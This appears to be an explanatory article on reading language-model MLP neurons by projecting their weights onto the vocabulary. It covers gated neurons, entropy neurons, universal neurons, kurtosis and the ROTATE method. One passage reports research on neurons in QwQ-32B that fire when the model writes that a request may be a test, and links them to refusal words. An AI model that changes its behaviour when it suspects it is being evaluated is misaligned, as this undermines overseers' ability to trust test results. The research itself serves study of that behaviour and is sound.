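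Suppose the gate vector is (1, 0), the input vector is (0, 1) and the concept direction is (1, 1). The two reading vectors are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept. If the stream is (3, 3), both readings are 3 and the activation is Swish(3) × 3, or about 8.6. If the stream is (3, 0), the input reading is zero and so is the activation. A neuron whose gate and input vectors were both (1, 0) would have an activation of about 8.6 in both cases. Ignoring the small negative values of Swish, a neuron with perpendicular vectors has positive activation in a quarter of the plane instead of half, so it detects the concept more precisely.

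The same arrangement creates a second way to activate. If the stream is (3, −3), the activation is −8.6 and the neuron subtracts its output vector. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes these two regimes in gated neurons generally. Both have a positive gate reading, and negative gate readings are uncommon in most neurons. For a gate reading g and an input reading u, the change to the stream that raises the activation fastest is roughly

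u × gate vector + g × input vector

When u is positive, this direction lies between the two reading vectors, as (1, 1) does in the example. When u is negative, the activation becomes more strongly negative along a mixture of the gate vector and the reversed input vector, such as (1, −1). This suggests projecting the sum and difference of the two reading vectors as well as each vector separately. The sum would show what makes the neuron add its output vector, and the difference would show what makes the neuron subtract that vector.

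### "Review" and "again" in OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons in OLMo-7B, one for each class. They mostly chose neurons whose output vectors singled out a few tokens most sharply. They projected each neuron's three weight vectors onto the vocabulary, then ran the model on 20 million tokens of its training text to find where each neuron activated most strongly.

Neuron 4737 in layer 28 is an enrichment neuron for "review", which is at the top of its output list. The cosine between its input and output vectors is 0.71, and its gate vector has a cosine of about 0.5 with each of them. When the residual stream already points towards "review", the gate and input readings are both positive, and the neuron strengthens that direction. Its highest activation, 13.75, came at a line break after the description of an e-book, where the text continued with "Reviews". Its most negative activation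 was only −2.25, in an unrelated sentence. The top of the output list describes this neuron well.

Neuron 9634 in layer 31, the last layer, is a depletion neuron for "again". Its output vector has a cosine of 0.72 with its gate vector and −0.85 with its input vector. The word "again" is at the bottom of its output list, so a positive activation suppresses the word. There are four cases, depending on the signs of the gate and input vectors' dot products with the hidden state.

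| State of the stream | Gate reading | Input reading | Activation | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence both for and against "again" | positive | positive | positive | suppresses it |
| Leans away from "again" | positive | negative | negative | promotes it |
| Leans weakly towards "again" | slightly negative | positive | slightly negative | promotes it |
| Leans strongly towards "again" | very negative | positive | near zero | almost none |

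The first case often occurs at punctuation, where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron keeps the similar word "again" from competing with them. In the second case, the text has no obvious connection to "again". They attribute this case to superposition, where unrelated text sometimes pushes the stream away from "again" by accident and the neuron corrects this. The third case occurs after words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation. In this case, which relies on the small negative values of Swish, a neuron classified as depletion reinforces the word it detects.

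These two neurons are unusual. Only 24 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons have the same combination of matching cosines as the "review" neuron, and 243 have the same combination as the "again" neuron. About 55% of the model's neurons are orthogonal output neurons and 35% are conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that they picked neurons they expected to be interpretable, all near the end of the model, and that their readings may not apply to polysemantic neurons or earlier layers.

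### Working out what the neuron will do

Projecting a neuron's input vector shows what the neuron detects, which may be the opposite of what it writes. For example, "YouTube" is the top token for both reading vectors of neuron 4101 in layer 29 of OLMo-7B, and the neuron activates on that word. But "YouTube" is almost at the bottom of its output list, and the words it promotes include "views", "channels" and forms of "subscribe". This makes sense for predicting text, since those words are more likely than a second "YouTube" to come straight after the first. Someone who read only the input list and clamped the neuron to a high positive value would directly lower the logit of "YouTube".

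Reading only the top of the output list is also risky. Neuron 10972 in layer 30 has "when" at the bottom of its list, and its strongest activation is −6.14, in a sentence that continues with "as soon as". The neuron promotes "when" by activating negatively. The sign of the activation determines which end of the list a neuron promotes.

You can sometimes predict that sign from the reading lists. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits each weight vector into several components with separate word lists, and works through one neuron whose gate and input lists both contain "negative". The lists predict a positive activation on code with comparison and negation operators, and the actual value was 2.76. A positive activation promotes words such as "negative" and "positive", along with minus signs and closing brackets. The lists predict a negative activation on a sentence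 about something that didn't happen until 1817, and the actual value was −4.53. The activation was larger in size on the text about the passage of time than on the text about negation, which you would not guess from the top of the neuron's output list.

Running text through the model shows the sign of a neuron's activation more directly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested 175 concepts on single tokens and found that these signs alone carry readable information about concepts.

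The streams of many models contain a direction that stays nearly constant whatever the text. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) shows that part of a gate vector can multiply this constant, which shifts the gate reading by a fixed amount and so sets the threshold at which the gate opens. That part still contributes to the gate vector's word list, although it is unrelated to any concept. Words high on a gate list may therefore reflect how easily the neuron activates rather than what activates it.

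### Entropy neurons

Even with the right sign, an output list does not show what the neuron does through later layers. Oh and colleagues examined every neuron in their 405-million-parameter models and found that most act through neurons in later layers. The few that visibly affect the logits are mostly in the last layers. A neuron can also act through later attention heads. In OLMo-7B, neuron 9996 of layer 30 promotes common English words when they are absent from the residual stream, but its output vector also pushes 15 attention heads in layer 31 to attend to the first token of the text, which has almost no effect.

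For a neuron in the last layer, the output list should fully describe the neuron. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception, entropy neurons, which change how widely the model spreads its probabilities while mostly leaving the order of the tokens alone. Entropy measures this spread, and is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it.

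Stolfo and colleagues found six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small by looking for long output vectors whose scores were almost the same for every token. Equal changes to all logits cancel out, so these neurons appeared to do nothing. But training penalises large weights, so the vectors should have shrunk if they had no function.

A singular value decomposition of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix shows that it maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions to nearly zero. The six neurons write almost entirely in these directions. Their output barely changes the logits directly, but it increases the stream's norm, so the final normalisation scales down everything else in the stream.

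A toy model with three dimensions shows the mechanism. Suppose "dog" has the unembedding vector (1, 0, 0) and "tax" has (0, 1, 0), so neither word's logit depends directly on the third dimension. Suppose also that normalisation rescales every vector to length 5. The stream (4, 3, 0) already has length 5, so the logits are 4 and 3. If these are the only two tokens, "dog" has a probability of 73%. An entropy neuron then adds (0, 0, 12), whose projection onto both words is zero. The stream becomes (4, 3, 12), with length 13, and rescaling shrinks it to about (1.5, 1.2, 4.6). "Dog" is still more likely than "tax", but its probability has fallen to 59%.

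To test this in real models, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average value and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They did this once with normalisation working as usual and once with the scaling factor frozen at its original value. Freezing it isolates the direct effect, which is what an output list describes. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed substantially for the six entropy neurons, where the direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

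Entropy neurons also exist in other model families. Rescaling accounts for about 80% of their effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, encourages these neurons to form. Of two otherwise identical Pythia models, the one trained with dropout had more directions that the unembedding matrix mapped nearly to zero.

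One of the six, neuron 2378, seems to act as a hedge. It makes correct predictions slightly worse but prevents large errors when GPT-2 is confident and wrong. It is especially active when text repeats and the model gives one next token a very high probability. When Stolfo and colleagues showed GPT-2 Small a 100-token passage twice and held this neuron's activation down to its average from the first pass, entropy during the repeat fell by up to 70%. The drop was at most 20% for phrases that recur naturally in web text.

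The most convincing later evidence comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), in which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed the mechanism by fine-tuning GPT-2 models so that normalisation always divided by a constant. Replacing any of three entropy neurons with its average increased the prediction error in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the modified model. Fine-tuning with normalisation left in place also weakened these neurons, so part of the decline has another cause, but only removing normalisation eliminated the effect. The modified model was also more confident than the original and less well calibrated.

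Baroni and colleagues also measured the error that a frozen scaling factor can introduce for ordinary components. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the estimated direct effect on the correct token's logit was off by about half on average. A projection can therefore identify the right words and still give a poor estimate of how much their logits change.

It is less clear how entropy neurons affect a model's answers. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy", then asked them to complete the same sentence. They argue that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. When they averaged out 12 of these neurons in Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's own knowledge switched to copying the context, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Only 0.4%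 of the answers based on the model's own knowledge switched, compared with 0.2% for random neurons, so the effect is small. They also found that entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have relatively short output vectors, so length isn't a reliable way to find them.

A better test is to compute how much of the output vector lies in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. This test uses only the weights, and Gerstner and Schütze found just two neurons in OLMo-7B that stood out on it. A high share still doesn't prove that a neuron controls confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined SAE features that write in these directions and found that some change entropy far more than random features do, while others hardly change it. It also helps to check the size of a neuron's token scores before reading its list, because sorting always puts some token first, even when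 all the scores are close to zero.

### Token-frequency neurons

Stolfo and colleagues also identified token-frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the token's log frequency. A projection does capture this effect, but the resulting list ranks tokens by frequency and has no topic.

Neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M, for example, makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, apparently because the model otherwise overpredicts common tokens. Removing the frequency direction before projecting, one of the fixes from the previous section, makes concept neurons easier to find, but it would hide much of what a neuron like this one does.

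## How many neurons read as a single concept

The "review" and "again" neurons show that a word list can describe a neuron well, but Gerstner and Schütze picked neurons they expected to be readable. To find out how common such neurons are, researchers have to sample neurons at random and decide in advance what counts as one concept. Nobody seems to have counted the neurons whose input and output are both about a single concept. The closest studies suggest that these are a small minority, found mostly in the middle and last layers.

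### Experts reading word lists

In their 2022 study, Geva and colleagues sampled 280 neurons, ten at random from each layer of the smallest GPT-2 and of WikiLM, the 16-layer model from the earlier key-value study. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing read the top 30 tokens of the output vector. Whenever at least four tokens had something in common, the student described the pattern and classified it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs). Patterns in WikiLM could also be classified as names, which make up much of its vocabulary.

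People can find patterns in almost any list of words, so the researchers also included ten random vectors with the same average and spread as the real ones.

| | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top tokens that fit a concept, real neurons | 55.1% | 37% |
| Top tokens that fit a concept, random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Concepts per real neuron | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Concepts per random vector | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

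In a list of 30 GPT-2 tokens, about 11 (37%) fit a concept when the list comes from a real neuron, and about 5 (16%) when it comes from a random vector. Random vectors score above zero because related words have similar unembedding vectors, so a direction near one of them is near the others too, and four related tokens are enough to count as a concept. The 37% therefore overstates how much we can learn about neurons from the lists, and the 21-point gap is a better guide.

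The kinds of concepts differed even more than the totals. In WikiLM's random vectors, the students found only patterns of names, and no semantic or syntactic concepts. In GPT-2, 24.9% of the real neurons' tokens belonged to a semantic concept, compared with 4% for the random vectors. These differences show that the real lists contain more than chance patterns.

These are percentages of tokens, so they don't give the share of neurons with one concept. An average of 1.1 concepts per neuron could mean that nearly every neuron has one, or that many have none and others have several. Even a neuron with exactly one concept could have 20 unrelated tokens among its top 30.

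The students may also have missed some concepts. They saw the tokens without context, and many were rare words or fragments of words. Some patterns, such as a list of European villages near rivers, required specialist knowledge to recognize. Geva and colleagues therefore consider their figures an underestimate.

They also projected the outputs of whole feed-forward layers, each of which mixes the output vectors of many neurons. When they excluded patterns of punctuation and very common words, only 19.7% of the top tokens fit a concept in WikiLM and 11.8% in GPT-2, slightly less than for the random vectors. Single neurons are therefore much easier to interpret than the layer outputs they add up to.

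Labelling one neuron took 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate, labelling every neuron in the smallest GPT-2 would take one person about 5,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, so larger studies need automatic measures.

### Far above chance and usually wrong

A readable list of tokens may still be a poor guide to when the neuron activates. In the 2020 key-value study, Geva and colleagues found the training text that most strongly activated each of the 65,536 neurons in WikiLM, and checked whether the next word in that text was the top token of the neuron's output vector.

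In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the agreement rate rose quickly, reaching at most 3.5%. A word picked at random from the 267,744-word vocabulary would match 0.0004% of the time.

A layer of WikiLM has 4,096 neurons. At a match rate of 3.5%, about 143 of them have a top token that matches the next word in the neuron's strongest text. Random guessing would produce a single match in about one layer out of 65. The match rate is nearly 9,000 times the chance level, so what a neuron reads is related to what it writes. But the top token is wrong for more than 96% of the neurons, so you can't predict the next word from it.

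The chance level is also very low because it treats all words as equally likely. About one in twenty words of English text is "the", so even a list that always started with "the" would often match. A stricter baseline would compare each neuron's top token with the text that most strongly activates a different neuron.

On the other hand, the test is harsh. A neuron fails if "dog" is at the top of its list but its strongest text continues with "puppy". A neuron also fails if it responds to a topic throughout a text, including at places where no word about the topic comes next.

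Geva and colleagues then turned each neuron's token scores into probabilities and took the 100 neurons with the highest top probability. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the top token was the next word in at least one of the 50 texts that activated the neuron most strongly.

A neuron needed only one match in 50 texts to pass, and those that passed varied widely in how often they matched. One with "part" at the top of its list matched in 92% of its texts, which included phrases like "in large part". Another, with "line" at the top, matched in 84%, including "ship of the line". A neuron with "jail" at the top matched in only two texts (4%). The neurons that matched most often seem to complete fixed phrases, which is useful for predicting text but isn't what most people mean by a concept.

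The neurons also looked more mixed in their inputs than in their outputs. Human experts examined the 25 texts that most strongly activated each of 160 WikiLM neurons, and noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of those texts. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, compared with 1.5 concepts in the output lists of the same model. These numbers aren't fully comparable, because two patterns can describe the same texts. For example, one neuron responded to military text that ended in "base" or "bases", which counts as both a topic and a shared last word. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as a shared last word, while topics were more common in the later layers.

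### Comparing descriptions with activations

The tokens in a neuron's list don't have to match a single word exactly if a language model can summarise the list. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried this on 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer. They gave the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens for each neuron's output vector to GPT-4o mini, which wrote a short description. A second model then wrote five sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones. The description passed if the neuron's average activation was higher on the sentences that fit.

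The researchers compared this with other ways of writing descriptions. The usual way is to show the model texts that strongly activate the neuron. They also tried clamping the neuron to a high value on 32 short random texts and listing the tokens whose logits changed most. Unlike a plain projection, that list includes the neuron's effects through later layers.

| Source of the description | Descriptions that passed |
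|---|---|
| Word list from the output vector | 71.2% |
| Measured changes in the logits | 74% |
| Strongly activating texts | 85.6% |
| Strongly activating texts and word list | 86.7% |
| Best of several descriptions from activating texts | 89.8% |

A worthless description would pass about half the time, because one of the two averages has to be higher. The 71.2% pass rate therefore overstates how many word lists yield a correct description. If correct descriptions always pass and the rest pass half the time, about 42% of the lists yield a correct one. By the same calculation, activating texts yield a correct description for about 71% of the neurons. These estimates are rough, since many descriptions are partly right.

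For gated neurons, the test also misses text that makes the activation strongly negative, because it uses only the highest activation in each sentence. Some word lists may have failed because they describe what the neuron does at negative activations.

In a second test, the researchers clamped one neuron or SAE feature at several strengths while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". A judge model received these texts and two sets produced by clamping other units, and had to pick the set that matched the unit's description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Word lists usually did better than activating texts, which makes sense because the projection estimates a unit's effect on the output. For feed-forward layers, even the best methods scored only 45 to 50%, compared with about 66% for SAE features of the residual stream.

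Combining the activating texts with the word list helped mainly in this second test. In the first, adding the word list raised the score from 85.6% to 86.7%, which is within the margin of error. Projecting a neuron's output vector adds little to what the activating texts show about when it activates, but may add a lot about what it does.

In one of the study's examples, a unit activates on text about business and finance but promotes tokens about war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest a unit for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

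Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both descriptions for 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B to see how often this happens. They used only features whose descriptions had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that combine into a fuller meaning | 23% |
| Word list gives a broader version of the concept | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

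SAE training is meant to produce features that each represent one concept, so ordinary neurons probably match less often. These features had also passed both tests, so they are a more favourable sample than a random one.

Word lists can also reveal triggers that a text search missed. Many SAE features are "dead", meaning no text in a large collection activates them. Prompts based on the word lists of 1,850 dead features activated 62% of those from the residual stream but only 9.1% of those from feed-forward layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was just a start-of-text marker followed by one token from the list.

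### Starting from the activations

You can also run the check in reverse, by first finding neurons that respond to a concept and then reading their word lists. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) did this for a very abstract concept, the idea that a request may be a test. They studied QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba that sometimes writes this idea in its reasoning. They compared each neuron's activation in those sentences with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning, and ranked all 1.77 million neurons by the difference relative to its spread.

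They then projected the output vectors of 20 neurons at the top of these rankings. They reversed the output vector of any neuron whose activation was lower in the sentences about tests, because gated neurons can act through negative activations. They also applied the learned normalisation weights before projecting, which avoids one of the distortions described earlier.

For nine of the 20 neurons, at least five of the ten top tokens were words such as "test", "testing" or their Chinese equivalents. For three of these nine, all ten tokens were about tests. Some of the other neurons had top tokens with a different theme, such as challenges, abilities, or words like "refuse", "avoid" and "safeguard". About five neurons had no clear theme.

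Of twenty neurons that respond unusually strongly to sentences about tests, only nine have a vocabulary list that is mostly about tests. Searching the lists for "test" would have missed the other eleven. Still, nine is far more than you would expect if activations and word lists were unrelated.

Some of the misses may be meaningful. After writing that a request might be a test, a model often discusses whether to refuse it, so a neuron could respond to text about being tested and promote words about refusal. Both descriptions would then be right, as "YouTube" and "subscribe" are for the neuron in OLMo-7B.

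### Vocabulary kurtosis

Both human labels and activating texts take time to collect. A much faster approach is to look at the distribution of a neuron's token scores. If a neuron is about dogs, a few tokens should have very high scores and nearly all the others should be close to zero. Vocabulary kurtosis measures this:

kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

The fourth power gives extreme scores much more weight. Subtracting 3 makes the kurtosis zero for a normal distribution, or bell curve, and roughly zero for a random vector.

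If 10 tokens in a vocabulary of 10,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the kurtosis is about 995. If 100 tokens score 1, it falls to about 95. In cases like these, the kurtosis is close to one divided by the fraction of tokens that score 1. If half the tokens score 1 and half score −1, the kurtosis is −2.

Kurtosis doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so ten dog breeds and ten unrelated words with the same scores give the same value. A few glitch tokens with very long unembedding vectors can also produce a high value. Kurtosis can find neurons with sharply peaked lists, but someone still has to read each list to judge whether it shows a single concept.

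Kurtosis is convenient for gated neurons because it stays the same when an output vector's sign is reversed. Skewness, which measures whether the extreme scores are mostly high or mostly low, changes sign.

### Universal neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* used kurtosis along with another sign that a neuron might be meaningful: whether several models learn it independently. If they do, the neuron is less likely to be an accident of training. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues ran five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first model, they looked in each of the other four for the neuron with the most correlated activations.

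With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by chance. To get a baseline, the researchers replaced the other models' neurons with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer and repeated the search for the best match. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with its best matches was more than 0.5 above this baseline.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 passed the test, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2. The researchers acknowledge that they have no principled reason for setting the threshold at 0.5.

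The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. They were inactive most of the time but occasionally activated very strongly, as you would expect of neurons that each respond to one specific thing. The most common type, found mainly in the first two layers, activated at one particular word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet each had a universal neuron that responded most strongly to that letter. Other neurons responded to the position in the text, to a comma in the previous token, or to places in Canada or Japan.

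Only some of these neurons represent concepts in the usual sense. A neuron that activates at position 50 whatever the text is about has a single function, but no word list would reveal it. One model could also have a neuron for dogs while another represents dogs with a mixture of neurons, in which case the dog neuron would be readable but not universal. The 1 to 5% suggests that models have only a small set of neurons in common, but it doesn't estimate how many neurons represent a single concept.

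In the later layers, almost all universal neurons had a clear effect on the vocabulary. Many were the prediction and suppression neurons described in the previous section. One promoted the years from 1700 to 2050, and another suppressed tokens with an opening bracket. Both types have high kurtosis. A third type split the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing those that don't.

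Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. The same pattern appeared in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Neurons that suppress years are most active when the next token is a year, so the right concept appears at the bottom of their lists. The researchers suggest that several such neurons, each somewhat unreliable, combine into a better estimate of whether a year comes next. If so, clamping one of them changes only part of that estimate.

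A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), examined five GPT-2 models at several points during training. Universal neurons appeared early, and over 80% of them were still universal at the next stage. Disabling them made the models' predictions significantly worse.

### Concept vectors

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found a set of neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B whose word lists are each about one concept. They called the neurons' output vectors concept vectors and used them to test unlearning methods, which are supposed to make a model forget a subject. Existing methods barely changed the concept vectors. Directly deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge, so for these neurons the word list does correspond to something the model uses.

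In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva compared the kurtosis of these concept vectors with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B, so neurons with one clear concept tend to have high kurtosis.

A neuron with high kurtosis isn't necessarily a concept vector. OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer, so about 550 neurons in a layer have a higher kurtosis than the median concept vector. If a layer contained ten concept vectors, the top 550 neurons would include about five of them and 545 other neurons. The comparison is also somewhat circular, because Hong and colleagues used vocabulary projections to find the concept vectors. They could not have found a neuron that responds to one concept but has a flat word list.

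High kurtosis develops during training. The typical kurtosis of OLMo 2 7B's output vectors starts near zero and rises sharply early in training, most of all around layers 15 to 20 and in the last layers. Other model families show a similar pattern across layers.

### Splitting a mixed neuron with ROTATE

Most neurons don't read as a single concept, but their weights may still be a sum of parts that each do. In the same paper, Avrahamy and colleagues introduce ROTATE, a method meant to recover these parts.

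The toy model from the first section shows why the ordinary word list isn't enough. In that model, "dog" is (1, 0), "cat" is (0.8, 0.6) and "tax" is (0, 1). A neuron with the output vector (1.41, 1.41), an equal mix of "dog" and "tax", has fixed scores of 1.41 for "dog", 1.41 for "tax" and 1.98 for "cat". "Cat" tops the list because its vector lies between the other two, even though it isn't one of the concepts that make up the neuron.

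ROTATE looks for vectors that are similar to the neuron's weight vector but have a more sharply peaked word list. It uses no text and never runs the model. With w for the weight vector and v for a candidate, it minimises

loss = −λ × log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cosine(v, w)

The first term shrinks as the kurtosis rises. The second shrinks as v gets closer to w, which stops the search from ending at a peaked direction unrelated to the neuron. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Because of the logarithm, raising the kurtosis from 100 to 200 lowers the first term about as much as raising it from 10 to 20.

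The search doesn't adjust v directly. It adjusts another vector h, which defines a mirror, and v is the reflection of w in that mirror. In matrix form, with I for the identity matrix, the reflection is

R = I − 2 h hᵀ / (length of h)²

In the toy model, one reflection turns (1.41, 1.41) into (2, 0), which puts "dog" at the top of the list and gives "tax" a score of zero. Another turns it into (0, 2), which puts "tax" at the top and gives "dog" zero. Reflections preserve length, and a single reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length. This explains why using two reflections, which together make a rotation, gave nearly the same results.

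Each search yields one vector, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel. A repeated search usually finds the same channel, so after each round ROTATE masks every token whose score lies more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. Masked tokens no longer affect the kurtosis, so the next search has to find a different set of tokens. ROTATE masks known glitch tokens from the start because the search often settles on them otherwise.

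The masking is essential. After 20 rounds with masking, the channels accounted for 78% of the length of a typical weight vector, compared with 19% without masking. The more common technique of subtracting each channel from the vector worked less well than masking. Different random starting values of h led to nearly the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matching channels across four runs on 50 neurons.

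Neurons differ in how well their channels fit a single concept. In one neuron of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the channels of the two reading vectors include instructions, acceptance, loyalty and control, and those of the output vector include "follow", "orders" and "obedience". Most of these fit one broad theme. In a neuron of Gemma-2-2B-it, no single concept covers all the channels, which include riding, platforms, schools and donkeys for the reading vectors and riding, parents and machinery for the output vector.

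ROTATE can't count a neuron's concepts, however. The researchers extract 50 channels from every weight vector, whether the neuron has one concept or many.

### Testing the channels

Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in the Gemma and Llama models. A language model described each channel of the gate vector, based on its 50 top tokens and the texts that activated it most. Describing the channels this way requires text, though finding them does not. Another model then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The channel counted as faithful if the neuron's activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fit.

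A second test measured completeness. A judge model read a text that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick the matching channel's description from five options. The other four described channels of other neurons. For comparison, the researchers took the 15 SAE features most similar to each gate vector and described them in two ways. The table gives the better result.

| Model and layer | Faithful: ROTATE | Faithful: SAE | Faithful: random | Complete: ROTATE | Complete: SAE |
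|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

SAE features scored from 33 to 49% on the first test. Guessing would give 20% on the second. ROTATE did better everywhere, though in three of the four layers 40 to 50% of its channels, or slightly more, failed the faithfulness test. The random baseline scored 17 to 25%, so a channel can pass without describing the neuron especially well. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SAEs, since they are trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose single neurons.

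The researchers also removed channels from the weights. They assigned each strongly activating text to the channel that responded to it most. Removing that channel brought the neuron's gate reading close to zero, while removing another channel hardly changed it. The drop to near zero follows from how they chose the channel. The small effect of removing other channels is more informative, because it suggests that a neuron's responses to different topics depend on largely separate parts of its weights.

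For output vectors, they used Patchscopes. The prompt gave each word twice, such as "cat" followed by "cat", so that the model would repeat whatever came next. They then inserted the neuron's output vector in place of the next word. Choosing the vector's scale is difficult. In Gemma, a token's vector has a length of about 100 to 150 and an output vector only about 0.5 to 2, so they multiplied the output vector by as much as 400.

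Removing a channel reduced the share of its tokens in the generated text by 87 to 90%. Removing a different channel raised that share by 14 to 24% on average, with large differences between neurons. For one Gemma neuron, words like "wasn't" and "didn't" fell from about 18% of the generated tokens to 2% when their channel was removed. This is good evidence that the output vector contains separable concepts, but it doesn't show how much each concept matters at the neuron's normal strength in ordinary text.

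### Why reading further down the list fails

A simpler way to look for several concepts in one neuron is to read further down its word list. You can treat the top 50 tokens as the first concept, mask them, treat the next 50 as the second, and so on. On 20 Gemma neurons, only 10% of the groups found this way were faithful, compared with 46 to 47% for ROTATE in the same layers. On the completeness test, the judge picked the right group in 4% of cases, below the 20% expected from guessing.

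The toy neuron suggests why. Tokens near the top of a mixed vector's list may match several concepts weakly and none strongly, as "cat" did. Reading further down the list turns up more such tokens, so it doesn't separate the concepts.

Real neurons seem to be much worse than the toy one. For 20 gate vectors in Gemma, the researchers looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens ranked in the neuron's ordinary list. Over 97% of them were outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, about what you would expect for tokens chosen at random.

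Ordinary projection may miss nearly everything in a mixed neuron, or many of the channels' tokens may have little to do with the neuron. The faithfulness and removal tests support the first interpretation for a good share of the channels. The result may also be partly because a channel often has only a handful of meaningful tokens, such as "ride", "riding" and "rides", and most of its top 50 is filler. Either way, a jumbled word list is not evidence that a neuron lacks readable concepts, just as it wasn't for SAE features.

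### Descriptions built from channels

Avrahamy and colleagues also combined the channels of each neuron's two reading vectors into descriptions of up to 50 words, one for positive activations and one for negative. For 150 random neurons in Llama, they compared these descriptions with two baselines that used activating texts. One baseline combined the texts with the ordinary word lists, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had recommended. The other was the "best of several" method from the earlier comparison. They gave a judge model an activating text and two descriptions, and it chose the description that better explained the activation.

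On the 100 strongest activations, the channel descriptions roughly tied with the combination of texts and word lists. On the next 400, the channel descriptions did clearly better, and won 63 to 69% of comparisons against the "best of several" descriptions. The strongest activations may show only some of the concepts a neuron responds to, so descriptions based on them can miss concepts that activate it more moderately.

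The scoring rules favour broad descriptions, though, because the judge was told to prefer a description if any of its themes explained the text, and not to penalise it for other themes. One winning description of a neuron covers sleep, dreaming, returning, bursting, central locations, hanging and code that filters lists. That may be accurate for a neuron with many concepts, but a description with enough themes will explain many texts by chance. This example also shows how far a typical neuron is from having a single concept.

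ROTATE can only find concepts that correspond to tokens. The researchers note that it misses entropy neurons and neurons that track a word's position in the text. Their main experiments cover two layers in each of two models, chosen partly because projection works well there. In a wider check, ROTATE beat the random baselines in every layer they tried, but scores were lower in the early layers of Llama, with 36 to 41% completeness in layers 4 and 8. ROTATE takes 6.7 hours to process one layer of Llama-3.1-8B on a single high-end graphics processor, whereas an ordinary projection takes seconds. To search a whole model, it would make sense to project every neuron first and use ROTATE only on the ones relevant to the question.

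## Clamping single neurons: "dog", "California" and other cases

You can also use vocabulary projection in reverse, by choosing a word and looking for the neuron that ranks it highest. Davies (2025), in *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B for words such as "dog" and "California", then clamped the neurons to see whether the model would produce the words. Each neuron could make its word very likely to come next, but the "California" neuron did so only when clamped to negative values.

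### TARS: removing a concept by reversing a vector

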